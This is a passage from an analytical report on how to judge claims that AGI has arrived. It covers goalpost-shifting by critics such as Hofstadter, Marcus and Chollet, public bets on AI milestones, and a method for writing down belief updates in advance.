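The comparison works for magic because we count something as magic only if ordinary methods can't explain it. Most people don't define intelligence that way. To extend the comparison to intelligence, one has to accept Feser's account of the mind first, which he defends at length elsewhere, and the argument about machines then adds little to that account.

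If he is right, no test result could show that a machine is intelligent. He isn't moving the goalposts, because he never set a milestone. But he also writes that AI programs can often be "tripped up", and that this reveals they don't understand what they say. If a lack of understanding makes such mistakes more likely, then the absence of such mistakes is at least slight evidence of understanding.

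Tim Maudlin, another philosopher who commented on Daily Nous, has a better argument. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. So behaviour is evidence of intelligence rather than intelligence by definition, and we should weigh it alongside everything else we know, including how the system works. Similarly, a shopper who judges fruit at a glance should look harder after learning that a nearby factory makes convincing fakes.

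Language models can't work by looking up replies in a table of this sort. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin answers, correctly, that size doesn't matter to his point, but it does matter to whether the models are more like the table or more like us. He treats the models as proof that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being impossibly large, which assumes that they are unintelligent.

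### Reliability, learning and action

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, base their reply mostly on evidence about how current systems behave. In one experiment they cite, people and language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but people held back when the evidence was thin, while models gave confident ratings even when the prompt said the evidence was uncertain. They also cite medical tests on which models stayed accurate after researchers removed key information, which suggests that the models hadn't been using it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the related point that rising scores can't show that AI meets the requirements for general intelligence if benchmarks test only some of them.

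Their economic evidence is weaker. They quote Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is a forecast, and it could come true even if AGI existed, provided companies adopted AI slowly enough.

Other parts of the reply are now out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long tasks and that their solutions to Erdős problems mostly recombined known techniques. Since then, an OpenAI model has disproved one of Erdős's major conjectures, and Astra can work on some projects for days. It is still unclear whether any AI proof goes beyond known techniques. Unreliability remains a serious objection, given Astra's poor results on routine business tasks.

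Learning on the job may be the largest remaining gap. Critics often object that models need far more data than children do, and Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who took one year. That reply addresses slow learning, but not the problem of a system that stops learning when its training ends and must rely on notes from then on. David Duffy, another commenter, compares this to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and says that such deficits don't make a person unintelligent. He is right that they don't, but someone who couldn't form new memories would be unable to do many jobs, and so might not meet the standard of "almost all cognitive tasks" either.

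Chen and colleagues argue against the need for a body by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner replied on Daily Nous that Hawking was still an embodied person who chose his own goals. He thinks the real concern is whether a system can respond to feedback from its surroundings and adapt. Robots that can't yet make coffee in a stranger's kitchen are evidence of a gap in that ability, though software agents also get feedback from the programs they run.

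Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in many environments, and that the economic definitions weakened it later. But economic usefulness was part of the term's meaning from the start. The physicist Mark Gubrud, who introduced it in 1997, used it for systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

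### Four checks

Four questions help to separate a fair revision from goalpost shifting:

1. Beforehand, did the proposer offer the test as sufficient for human-level AI, as necessary for it, or as a sign that it was coming?
2. Does any evidence apart from the pass show that the test was flawed?
3. Did the proposer fix the new criterion before seeing how the next system did on it?
4. Would the same person have treated a failure as evidence against the machine?

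The original claim matters because only someone who called a test sufficient must either accept that AGI has arrived or admit a mistake.

Independent evidence that the test was flawed matters because a machine that had the ability would also pass. The argument "It passed, but machines aren't intelligent, so the test was bad" is circular. A critic could instead look for evidence by rewording the questions, examining how the system works or trying it on other tasks.

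*Summits and Goalposts* uses an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos to explain why the new criterion should come first. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers who trusted Newton proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Defenders of the Earth-centred universe also revised their theory, by adding circles to the planets' paths, but these changes explained only what people had already seen.

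Sometimes people notice a criterion only when a machine gets close to meeting it. *Summits and Goalposts* describes a student with friends she knew only through text. Thinking about AI companions made her realise that she expected those friends to meet up with her if they were ever nearby. Adding such a criterion late is fair as long as it also applies to people and to the next machine.

The last check follows from the rule that a result counts as evidence only if the opposite result would have counted the other way. If a pass would not improve a critic's opinion of a model, the critic has no reason to publish the model's failures as evidence.

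### Hofstadter changes his mind twice

In a 1979 book, Hofstadter predicted that only a generally intelligent program would be unbeatable at chess, though he called this speculation. When he later said "so what?" about Deep Blue, he was dropping a test he had proposed himself. He also knew that people tend to redefine AI this way, since the same book quotes Tesler's saying in the form "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". His original claim was wrong, but revising it was fair because he had good independent evidence that the test was flawed. Deep Blue's method was public and useless for most other tasks.

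Hofstadter then turned to language, writing in *The Atlantic* in January 2018 that Google Translate handled text without understanding it. In June 2022 he published in *The Economist* some absurd questions that he and David Bender had put to GPT-3. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, the model gave a time of about 18 hours, an answer Hofstadter called "cluelessly clueless".

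A year later, after the release of GPT-4, he told an interviewer how traumatic it was "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He expected AI to eclipse people soon, and he listed the defeat of Kasparov among the events that had changed his mind. He had counted GPT-3's failures against it, and he counted later successes in AI's favour. But he hadn't said in advance what would change his mind, so we can't use the checks to judge whether he changed it by the right amount.

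### Marcus's questions

For years, Gary Marcus has published lists of questions that language models get wrong. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020), he showed that GPT-2 continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". He concluded that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches". That August, he and Ernest Davis published harder questions for GPT-3. In one, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

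In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the same questions to a later version of GPT-3, and *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reports GPT-4's answers to them.

| Questions | Original result, 2020 | Later GPT-3, June 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that GPT-2 failed | 0 | 5 to 7 | 9 |
| Six that GPT-3 failed | 0 | 4.5 | 6 |
| The whole GPT-3 set, about 80 | 45% | 50% | not tested |

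Alexander retested only questions that the older models had failed, so he could find improvements but no new mistakes. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran their whole set and found some new mistakes. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

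Their own set was skewed in the other direction, because they had designed the questions to be hard and thrown out any that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly. They also marked strictly. One answer told a diner without a spoon to ask for one, but they failed it because it went on to suggest a fork. With about 80 questions, a rise of five points could easily be chance, so the rerun doesn't show whether there was much progress. GPT-4's perfect score is more impressive, although the questions had been online for years. Someone who reworded a couple of them got equally good answers.

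In June 2022 Marcus wrote in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that "The overall goalposts have remained the same" and that he and Davis had set them out in a 2019 book. His main complaint, that these systems are unreliable, did stay the same. In 2020 he and Davis said of GPT-3 that "you can never really trust what it says", in 2022 he said such systems weren't "stable or trustworthy", and in 2026 he and his colleagues still listed reliability among the missing properties.

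However, his examples have changed. The 2020 questions covered six areas, including physical, biological and social reasoning. In March 2023 he complained that GPT-4 couldn't understand the word "third", after it had trouble picking out the third word of a sentence. In February 2025 he criticised ChatGPT for leaving some states out of a table meant to list all fifty. Benjamin Todd replied, in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, that Marcus had used the free version, and that the paid model o1 listed every state.

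Marcus does worst on the fourth check. In 2022 he agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he saw "zero qualitative change" and put the improvement down to more data. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he objected that he had never claimed the failures proved anything. That is fair, but if a wrong answer about grape juice is evidence, even short of proof, that a model lacks an understanding of the world, a right one is at least slight evidence that it has some.

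Marcus has said what would change his mind. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4, and wrote of such weaknesses, "If that ever changes, I can retire." Alexander turned the bet down in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to succeed, so the bet could not have settled their disagreement. Marcus's later wager with the policy researcher Miles Brundage is a better test because it lists particular tasks and has a deadline. Marcus hasn't said how reliable AI must be, so it is undecided whether AI has met his demand for reliability.

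### Chollet's versions

Chollet does well on most of the checks. Before o3's result in December 2024, he had lowered his 2019 claim about what solving ARC would show, and he had independent evidence that the test was weak because brute-force programs could solve many of the puzzles. He also predicted how o3 would do on the second version before anyone had tested o3 on it. His foundation took both low and high scores seriously, counting low ones as evidence that AGI was absent and high ones as real progress.

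*Summits and Goalposts* concludes that a fourth version would not be goalpost shifting either, because each new version tests a stated theory of what AI still lacks. That conclusion, reached while the best models were scoring below 1% on the third version, now seems premature. Chollet's standing criterion is that nobody can any longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, but it sets no limit on how long the search for such tasks may go on. A fourth version that tested open-ended innovation would abandon that criterion and need its own justification.

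### Lowering the bar

In early 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia, which invests in AI companies, announced that AGI had arrived and defined it as "the ability to figure things out". Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, quotes the firm admitting that its agents still invent facts and sometimes "charge confidently down exactly the wrong path". Sequoia called such failures increasingly fixable. Its definition sets no threshold for how many things a system must figure out, or how often, so no failure could count against the claim.

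At a Stanford event in March 2024, Jensen Huang said that if AGI meant doing well on every test people could think of, AI would get there within five years. In September 2026 he declared that AGI had arrived, without mentioning tests. It hadn't arrived by his earlier, clearer standard, because Astra had failed most of the Erdős problems that Epoch gave it and more than half of the business tasks on AutomationBench. Huang didn't explain why he abandoned that standard, which no person could meet, though he may have had good reasons.

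OpenAI's position has also become vaguer. Its 2018 charter set an economic standard, but by September 2026 Greg Brockman was calling AGI more of a spiritual concept.

Chen and colleagues are harder to judge. They gave reasons for each thing they didn't require, and some of those reasons would hold even if AI didn't exist, since nobody expects a person to be perfect or to know everything. But they published their levels of evidence after AI had won olympiad medals, and they set the required standard just below discoveries AI had not yet made. The fourth check would settle whether they fitted the standard to the results, but to apply it we would need to know what they would have concluded if the models had failed at the olympiads.

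## What have bets and dated predictions shown?

People who bet on a milestone have to agree on the terms before they see the result, which makes it much harder to change the criteria afterwards. Sceptics of rapid AI progress have lost two well-known bets and will probably lose a third, in each case because AI did better on exams than they expected. The sceptic is ahead in a fourth bet, which covers ten harder tasks.

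### Seven milestones by 2026

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who study trends in AI, thought this was far too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by 1 January 2026.

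| Milestone | Reached by the deadline? |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of the MMLU exam | Probably not |
| A training run of 10³⁰ calculations, or on hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Disputable |
| Over 90% on the MATH problems without a calculator | Yes, in 2024 |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS | No published score |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes, in July 2025 |
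| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away, at close to human speed | Not publicly shown |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | Not shown |

They offered even odds, and a forum user called Tomás B. accepted, with each side staking $500. They also offered the same bet with a deadline of 1 January 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour, and Nathan Helm-Burger accepted, risking $1,500 against their $500. At those odds, Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even, and Barnett said he expected to lose. Few others accepted, but this is weak evidence about what people believed, because someone in Helm-Burger's position would tie up $1,500 for almost eight years to earn $500, a return of less than 4% a year.

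AI reached two of the milestones, both in mathematics, which was just enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose both bets. The wording matters for several of the others. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, but the bet required over 80% in all 57 subjects. Aryo Gema and colleagues later found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, so even a model that knew the subject perfectly might not score over 80%. Developers stopped reporting scores on APPS, which Barnett had partly foreseen. He wrote in a comment on the Manifold question *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that he would probably lose unless something weird happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks.

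The physical milestones held up better. In 2025, the company Figure released a video of a robot loading a dishwasher, but the video gave no failure rate, and Barnett and Besiroglu had ruled out such videos. Tesla would have had to publish how often drivers intervened to prevent a mistake, and it hasn't.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. AI does not seem to have clearly reached any of the seven milestones by then, so they paid because they expected to lose. In a retrospective, Barnett called almost all of his reasoning about the milestones poor, though he still thought he had been right about the dishwasher. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, but when he looked at the problems, he estimated that about 80% needed only routine methods. He had also chosen 100,000 miles as a human-level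 standard for driving without noticing that most people drive further than that in their lives.

Barnett changed some of his forecasts more than others. Over about two years, he moved his median date for AI that does very well on college exams from around 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from around 2070 to 2047. One commenter argued that he should go further and accept the short timelines he had bet against. Barnett replied that regulation or war could delay the effects of even very impressive software.

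Besiroglu has since bet on the other side. According to Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, he bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Olympiad is a contest for high-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In late 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon. They chose the question of whether an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

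Christiano and Yudkowsky bet no money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit". Yudkowsky had given that result twice the probability Christiano had, so after a gold, someone who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of Christiano's. If no AI won gold, Christiano's relative weight would rise by a factor of only about 1.1, the ratio of the probabilities they had given that outcome (0.92 / 0.84). Christiano later added that it would be reasonable not to change the weights much, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

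Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, and solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. But under a rule Christiano had set beforehand, problem 3 counted as the hardest if it was about combinatorics and problem 6 was about algebra. That was the case in 2024, and DeepMind's systems did not solve problem 3. They also took up to three days on some problems, much longer than the contest allows.

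In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced scores of 35 out of 42 on the International Math Olympiad, the threshold for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that its model worked under the same rules as the students, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools. Wei had underestimated the pace of progress. In 2021 he predicted that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought other people were too optimistic, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

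People could have argued about whether this settled the bet. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano wanted to judge only an AI built before the contest, as he explained on the Manifold page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. They had also borrowed rules from a challenge for computer-checkable proofs, but the winning models wrote theirs in ordinary language. Christiano didn't insist on any of these points. According to a comment on his post, he confirmed the result, and the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour.

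The win was partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were unusually easy for an Olympiad, and the sixth, which neither solved, was unusually hard. Christiano had warned that gold was a noisy target because, with four contests to choose from, one might suit machines. But even with better luck, he would probably have won only on a technicality, since several AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

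Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He does not seem to have said publicly whether it did.

### Caplan's economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT one of his labour economics midterms in early 2023, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised, and he compared enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. Barnett, who had bet against rapid progress a year earlier, bet Caplan $500 at even odds that an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029.

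About two months after the bet, GPT-4 got an A on the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. Caplan then wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades, and that GPT-4 was the wolf. The bet is formally still open in late 2026. An old copy of Manifold's listings shows a 7% chance of Caplan winning, and today's models seem unlikely to do worse than GPT-4.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed to a bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage should be at least 91% confident of winning. However, each has promised to donate his sum whatever happens, so the result will only decide who picks the charities.

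A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The AI can be adapted somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight passes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. The verdicts below are rough, because nobody seems to have tested AI on the tasks exactly as written.

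| Task | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers | Undecided |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably reached |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Undecided |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Partly reached |
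| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Undecided |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Not shown |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Not shown |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Probably reached |

On video games, Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June 2026 after about 50 hours, and GPT-6 Astra did very well on the small games of ARC-AGI-3. But Planned Obsolescence reports that in the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, AI agents won six of ten runs at the easiest setting and none of 21 runs two levels up. The last task, converting proofs, became easier after mathematicians raised objections. The AI now has to convert proofs from 20 papers that rely mostly on results already in the computer's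 library, and it must get all 20 right.

Brundage will lose unless AI completes at least one of the prize-calibre tasks, because the other seven aren't enough. A book or screenplay seems far off, since Cotra said in August 2026 that AI agents still write poorly. A discovery may be his best chance, though the recent mathematical results may not count as paradigm-shifting science. He would also need nearly all the other tasks, including writing bug-free code, which is hard even for human programmers. Marcus is therefore more likely to win, though fourteen months remain and the judges have wide discretion.

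Neither man appears to have commented recently on where the bet stands. In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and Taylor judged that he was right. Brundage still expected something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

### Forecasters who marked their own work

Brundage had been testing his own judgement for years. In January 2017 he published forecasts for the year, with his confidence in each, and he scored them in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). Seven of the eleven that counted came true, in line with the seven or eight implied by his average confidence of 70%. He reported a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by giving every forecast a 50% chance. His calculation included a forecast he had said he was leaving out, and without it the score is 0.21.

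Brundage did best when he extended a trend line. For example, he expected the best AI to reach a median score of 300% to 500% across dozens of Atari games, where 100% is a professional tester's score, and it reached 434%. But that system used far more computing power than earlier ones, and the best system with similar resources reached only 223%. Brundage had not said whether computing power mattered. If he had required comparable resources, three of his successes would have become failures and his Brier score would have been 0.30, which is worse than guessing.

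All four of his mistakes were overestimates of progress. He thought he had trusted a few optimistic experts too much, but he also noted that some of his forecasts had no upper limit, so AI could not have exceeded them. He narrowly missed with his prediction that a deep learning program would finish in the top three of a tournament for the strategy game StarCraft, where one came fourth.

In January 2026, Cotra made ten predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, she listed one task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing and another that she gave it about a 20% chance of doing. She scored the predictions in August in a post called "Hurtling through 2026".

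| Area | 80% task | In August | 20% task | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
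| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of milestones reached only weakly supports this. Her percentages imply about five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrive steadily. AI had four if the visual novel and the paper both count. Whether the paper counts depends on how strictly her wording is read. AI had proved new theorems, but her prediction specified a paper written from scratch, and several people told her that AI couldn't yet explain its results well enough. She decided that AI had met the prediction "in spirit".

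She did not think the early passes should automatically make her expect extreme outcomes sooner. She had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

### How much should one result count?

The sceptics in these bets mostly underestimated AI, but Taylor looked at a collection of public predictions about 2025 and found that most were too optimistic. Elon Musk, for example, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Taylor points out that people who make bold predictions about the near future tend to be optimists. Public bets often start when a sceptic challenges one of them, so neither the bets nor the predictions show whether people in general overestimate AI.

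These bets are also not fully independent. The 2025 Olympiad result settled Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky and was one of the two milestones that made Barnett and Besiroglu lose their bet, so these are not two separate failures of scepticism.

A single win is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. Someone who initially trusted both men equally would need to see five independent wins like Yudkowsky's before favouring him by more than 20 to 1. The lesson from one round can also reverse quickly. Cotra overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in her forecasts for 2025, then concluded that she had been too cautious about 2026.

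Losing a bet also doesn't settle how much else the loser should reconsider. Besiroglu went on to bet on AI in mathematics, while Caplan accepted that GPT-4 was impressive but still doubts that AI will transform the economy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan bets against Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy, adjusted for inflation, is at least four times its 2024 size or at most half of it in any year up to 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000, so Karnofsky needs only a 17% chance of winning for the bet to be worth making. Fourfold growth in twenty years would average about 7% a year, roughly twice the usual rate. Caplan will judge the result himself.

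## How can a change of mind be fixed in advance, and has anyone acted on one?

People who bet on a milestone agree beforehand on who pays, but each side usually decides afterwards what the result means. A *pre-committed update* is a written statement, made before the result, of how someone's belief or action will change if AI passes the milestone and if it fails. A 2017 essay explains why it is risky to wait and see how a milestone feels once AI has passed it.

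### Smoke and fire alarms

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no milestone would ever make it obvious to everyone that it was time to act. He began with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. People in a group check whether anyone else looks worried, while trying to look calm themselves.

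A fire alarm gets people to leave even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected the signs of AGI to be like smoke, because someone could always argue that the latest task was easier than people had thought. He also doubted that experts would see AGI coming, and cited Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Yudkowsky's examples are one-sided, though. In 1958 many of Bar-Hillel's colleagues thought that good machine translation was close, when it was still decades away.

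Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel at which well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other said that no system would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, whatever technique it used.

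Both forecasts seem to have held. When Yudkowsky wrote the essay, a paper had already reported a score of up to 70% on Winograd schemas, and about a year of the two-year forecast remained. No system reached 80% on the standard set until 2019, when RoBERTa passed 90%, so the forecast was right by only a few months. The dishwasher forecast had a much wider margin. As of late 2026, no developer appears to have published a failure rate for a robot doing this job in ordinary homes.

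The panellists were therefore better forecasters than they appear in the story. Yudkowsky objected mainly to their silence, because he thought people who were sure what AI could not do for decades should have had several safe two-year predictions ready.

### How much time does a canary leave?

Etzioni's claim that passing a canary milestone would leave "ample time" to prepare depends on the milestone. *Response to Oren Etzioni* objected that some would be passed only when AGI was close, because an AI doctor, for example, would need to combine so many abilities. It compared his advice to cutting the budget for disease control until a local epidemic begins.

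Etzioni never said how many years of warning he meant. Machines passed his easiest canary, holding a substantive conversation, in 2022 or 2023. There is still no agreement that AGI exists, so by most definitions that canary has given at least three years' warning. The arrival of a machine that chose and framed its own learning problems might give much less.

The longer before AGI a canary dies, the more time it leaves to respond, but the weaker the evidence it gives that AGI is coming. The warning has to come early enough for the response to be ready in time. If reliable off-switches take five years to develop, a canary that dies two years before AGI is three years too late, even if it is strong evidence.

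Yudkowsky thought anyone who wanted to wait should produce "a worked table of timed responses" showing what to start and when. He suspected that people without one were just procrastinating. A pre-committed update is such a table with test results instead of dates.

### Why both outcomes matter

An update fixed in advance needs a stated new belief for both a pass and a failure, because the average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, has to equal the present belief. The less likely outcome therefore has to move the belief further. In the example from the start of the report, a pass has probability 0.32 and raises the belief from 20% to 50%, while a failure has probability 0.68 and lowers it to about 6%.

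A sceptic with the same starting belief might say that a pass would change nothing, but that a failure would lower their estimate to 10%. The weighted average of their two estimates is 0.32 × 20% + 0.68 × 10%, or about 13%. If they mean what they say, they should already believe 13%. If they do believe 20% and a pass wouldn't change that, they can't count a failure as support for their scepticism either.

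Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake. Someone who would go to 50% after a pass but stay at 20% after a failure would end up at about 30% on average, and so should already be there. Writing down both numbers shows either mistake before the result is known.

A written forecast also shows how surprising a result was, as with METR's November 2026 report on the speed-up at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors), says the report shortened many people's timelines, though his own barely moved because he had expected something like it. He recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's 95% interval starts at 1.5, so Greenblatt had good reason to change his mind, unless the two figures measure different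 things.

### A form for one open milestone

Wozniak's coffee test is still open, and ordinary people could watch a robot attempt it. Suppose an official who plans job training for a city wants to know whether to prepare for machines that can do nearly every job. The official might fill in a form like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | By the end of 2032, machines will match the median worker in 95% of occupations |
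| Belief now | 10% |
| Exact test | In ten homes it has never seen, a robot makes coffee within 20 minutes, using what it finds there and with nobody controlling it. It then does a second chore that the judges draw by lot. It must manage both in at least eight homes. |
| Allowed targeting | Any training on household chores, except in the test homes |
| Deadline | 31 December 2028 |
| Belief after a pass | 23% |
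| Belief after a failure | 3% |
| Judges | Three roboticists, chosen jointly by an optimist and a sceptic |
| Action after a pass | Within three months, draft a plan for retraining people in manual jobs |
| Action after a failure | Keep the present courses and look again in 2030 |

These beliefs follow from assuming that a robot would pass with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. These probabilities are invented, and the official should replace them with their own. The test includes a second chore because a company could otherwise target it by building a robot that makes excellent coffee but can do nothing else, which would make a pass less informative.

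A failure here means robots tried the test and did not pass. If nobody attempts it, the official has learned very little and should stay near 10%. Forms like this need a rule for that case, because developers often lose interest in a test before anyone settles it, as they did with the programming problems in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet.

The action matters as much as the numbers. Drafting a plan takes little effort, so it can be worth doing at 23% when it wasn't at 10%, even though 23% is still well below even odds and someone could easily treat it as a reason to do nothing.

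### Several passes by one system

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on both ARC-AGI-3 and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Multiplying the odds once for each test would be correct only if the two results were independent pieces of evidence. If each pass had a likelihood ratio of 4, multiplying twice would turn odds of 1:4 into 4:1 and raise a belief from 20% to 80%.

That calculation is right only if passing one test makes a system no more likely to pass the other, both when general ability is near and when it isn't. But the same training and computing power may help with both, and a single capability number predicts a model's scores on many benchmarks fairly well. So once a system has passed the first test, passing the second is less surprising.

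Suppose the first pass has already raised the belief to 50%. A system that passed the first test would pass the second with probability 0.95 if general ability is near and 0.7 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for the second pass is 0.95 / 0.7, or about 1.4, so the belief rises only to 58%. If any system that passed the first test were certain to pass the second, the second pass would not change the belief.

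Two very different tests are more informative than two similar ones. If a system mastered research mathematics and could also make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, it would be harder to attribute both abilities to one successful training method. Anyone who plans in advance how to update on several milestones should therefore write an update for each combination of results, or at least say how much a second pass would change their view after the first.

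### When the pass comes by a surprising route

A critic of such forms might say that nobody can know what passing a milestone means until they see how the system did it, as with Deep Blue. Yudkowsky explains that such surprises are common because people are unsure how hard various tasks are for machines, and the first impressive tasks that AI manages will tend to be those whose difficulty they overestimated most. He learned little about AGI from Deep Blue but more from AlphaGo, because AlphaGo seemed to apply fairly general methods to Go.

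This is a good reason to write separate updates for different routes. The table splits the pass in the 20% example into two kinds, again with invented numbers.

| Result | Chance if general ability is near | Chance if it is not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose system passes | 0.7 | 0.05 | 78% |
| Only a program built for the test passes | 0.1 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Nothing passes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6% |

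The two kinds of pass still average 50%. But a pass by a special-purpose program now lowers the belief slightly, from 20% to 14%, because such a pass is more likely if general systems are still weak. Someone who had written this down before 1997 could have discounted Deep Blue's win without changing their criteria afterward.

Systems will pass some milestones by routes nobody expected, and following the form blindly would then be silly. The writer can revise the numbers but should publish the old ones next to the new ones and give evidence about how the system works. They should be just as willing to revise after a surprising failure. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the harness discarded its reasoning.

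Nobody knows the chance that a limited robot would pass the coffee test, so one could object that a figure like 23% is falsely precise. But if the official thinks the chance is between 0.2 and 0.6, their belief in the hypothesis after a pass should be between 13% and 31%. Unlike the statement "I would take a pass seriously", this range, though wide, rules out treating a pass as evidence against the hypothesis or concluding that the hypothesis is probably true.

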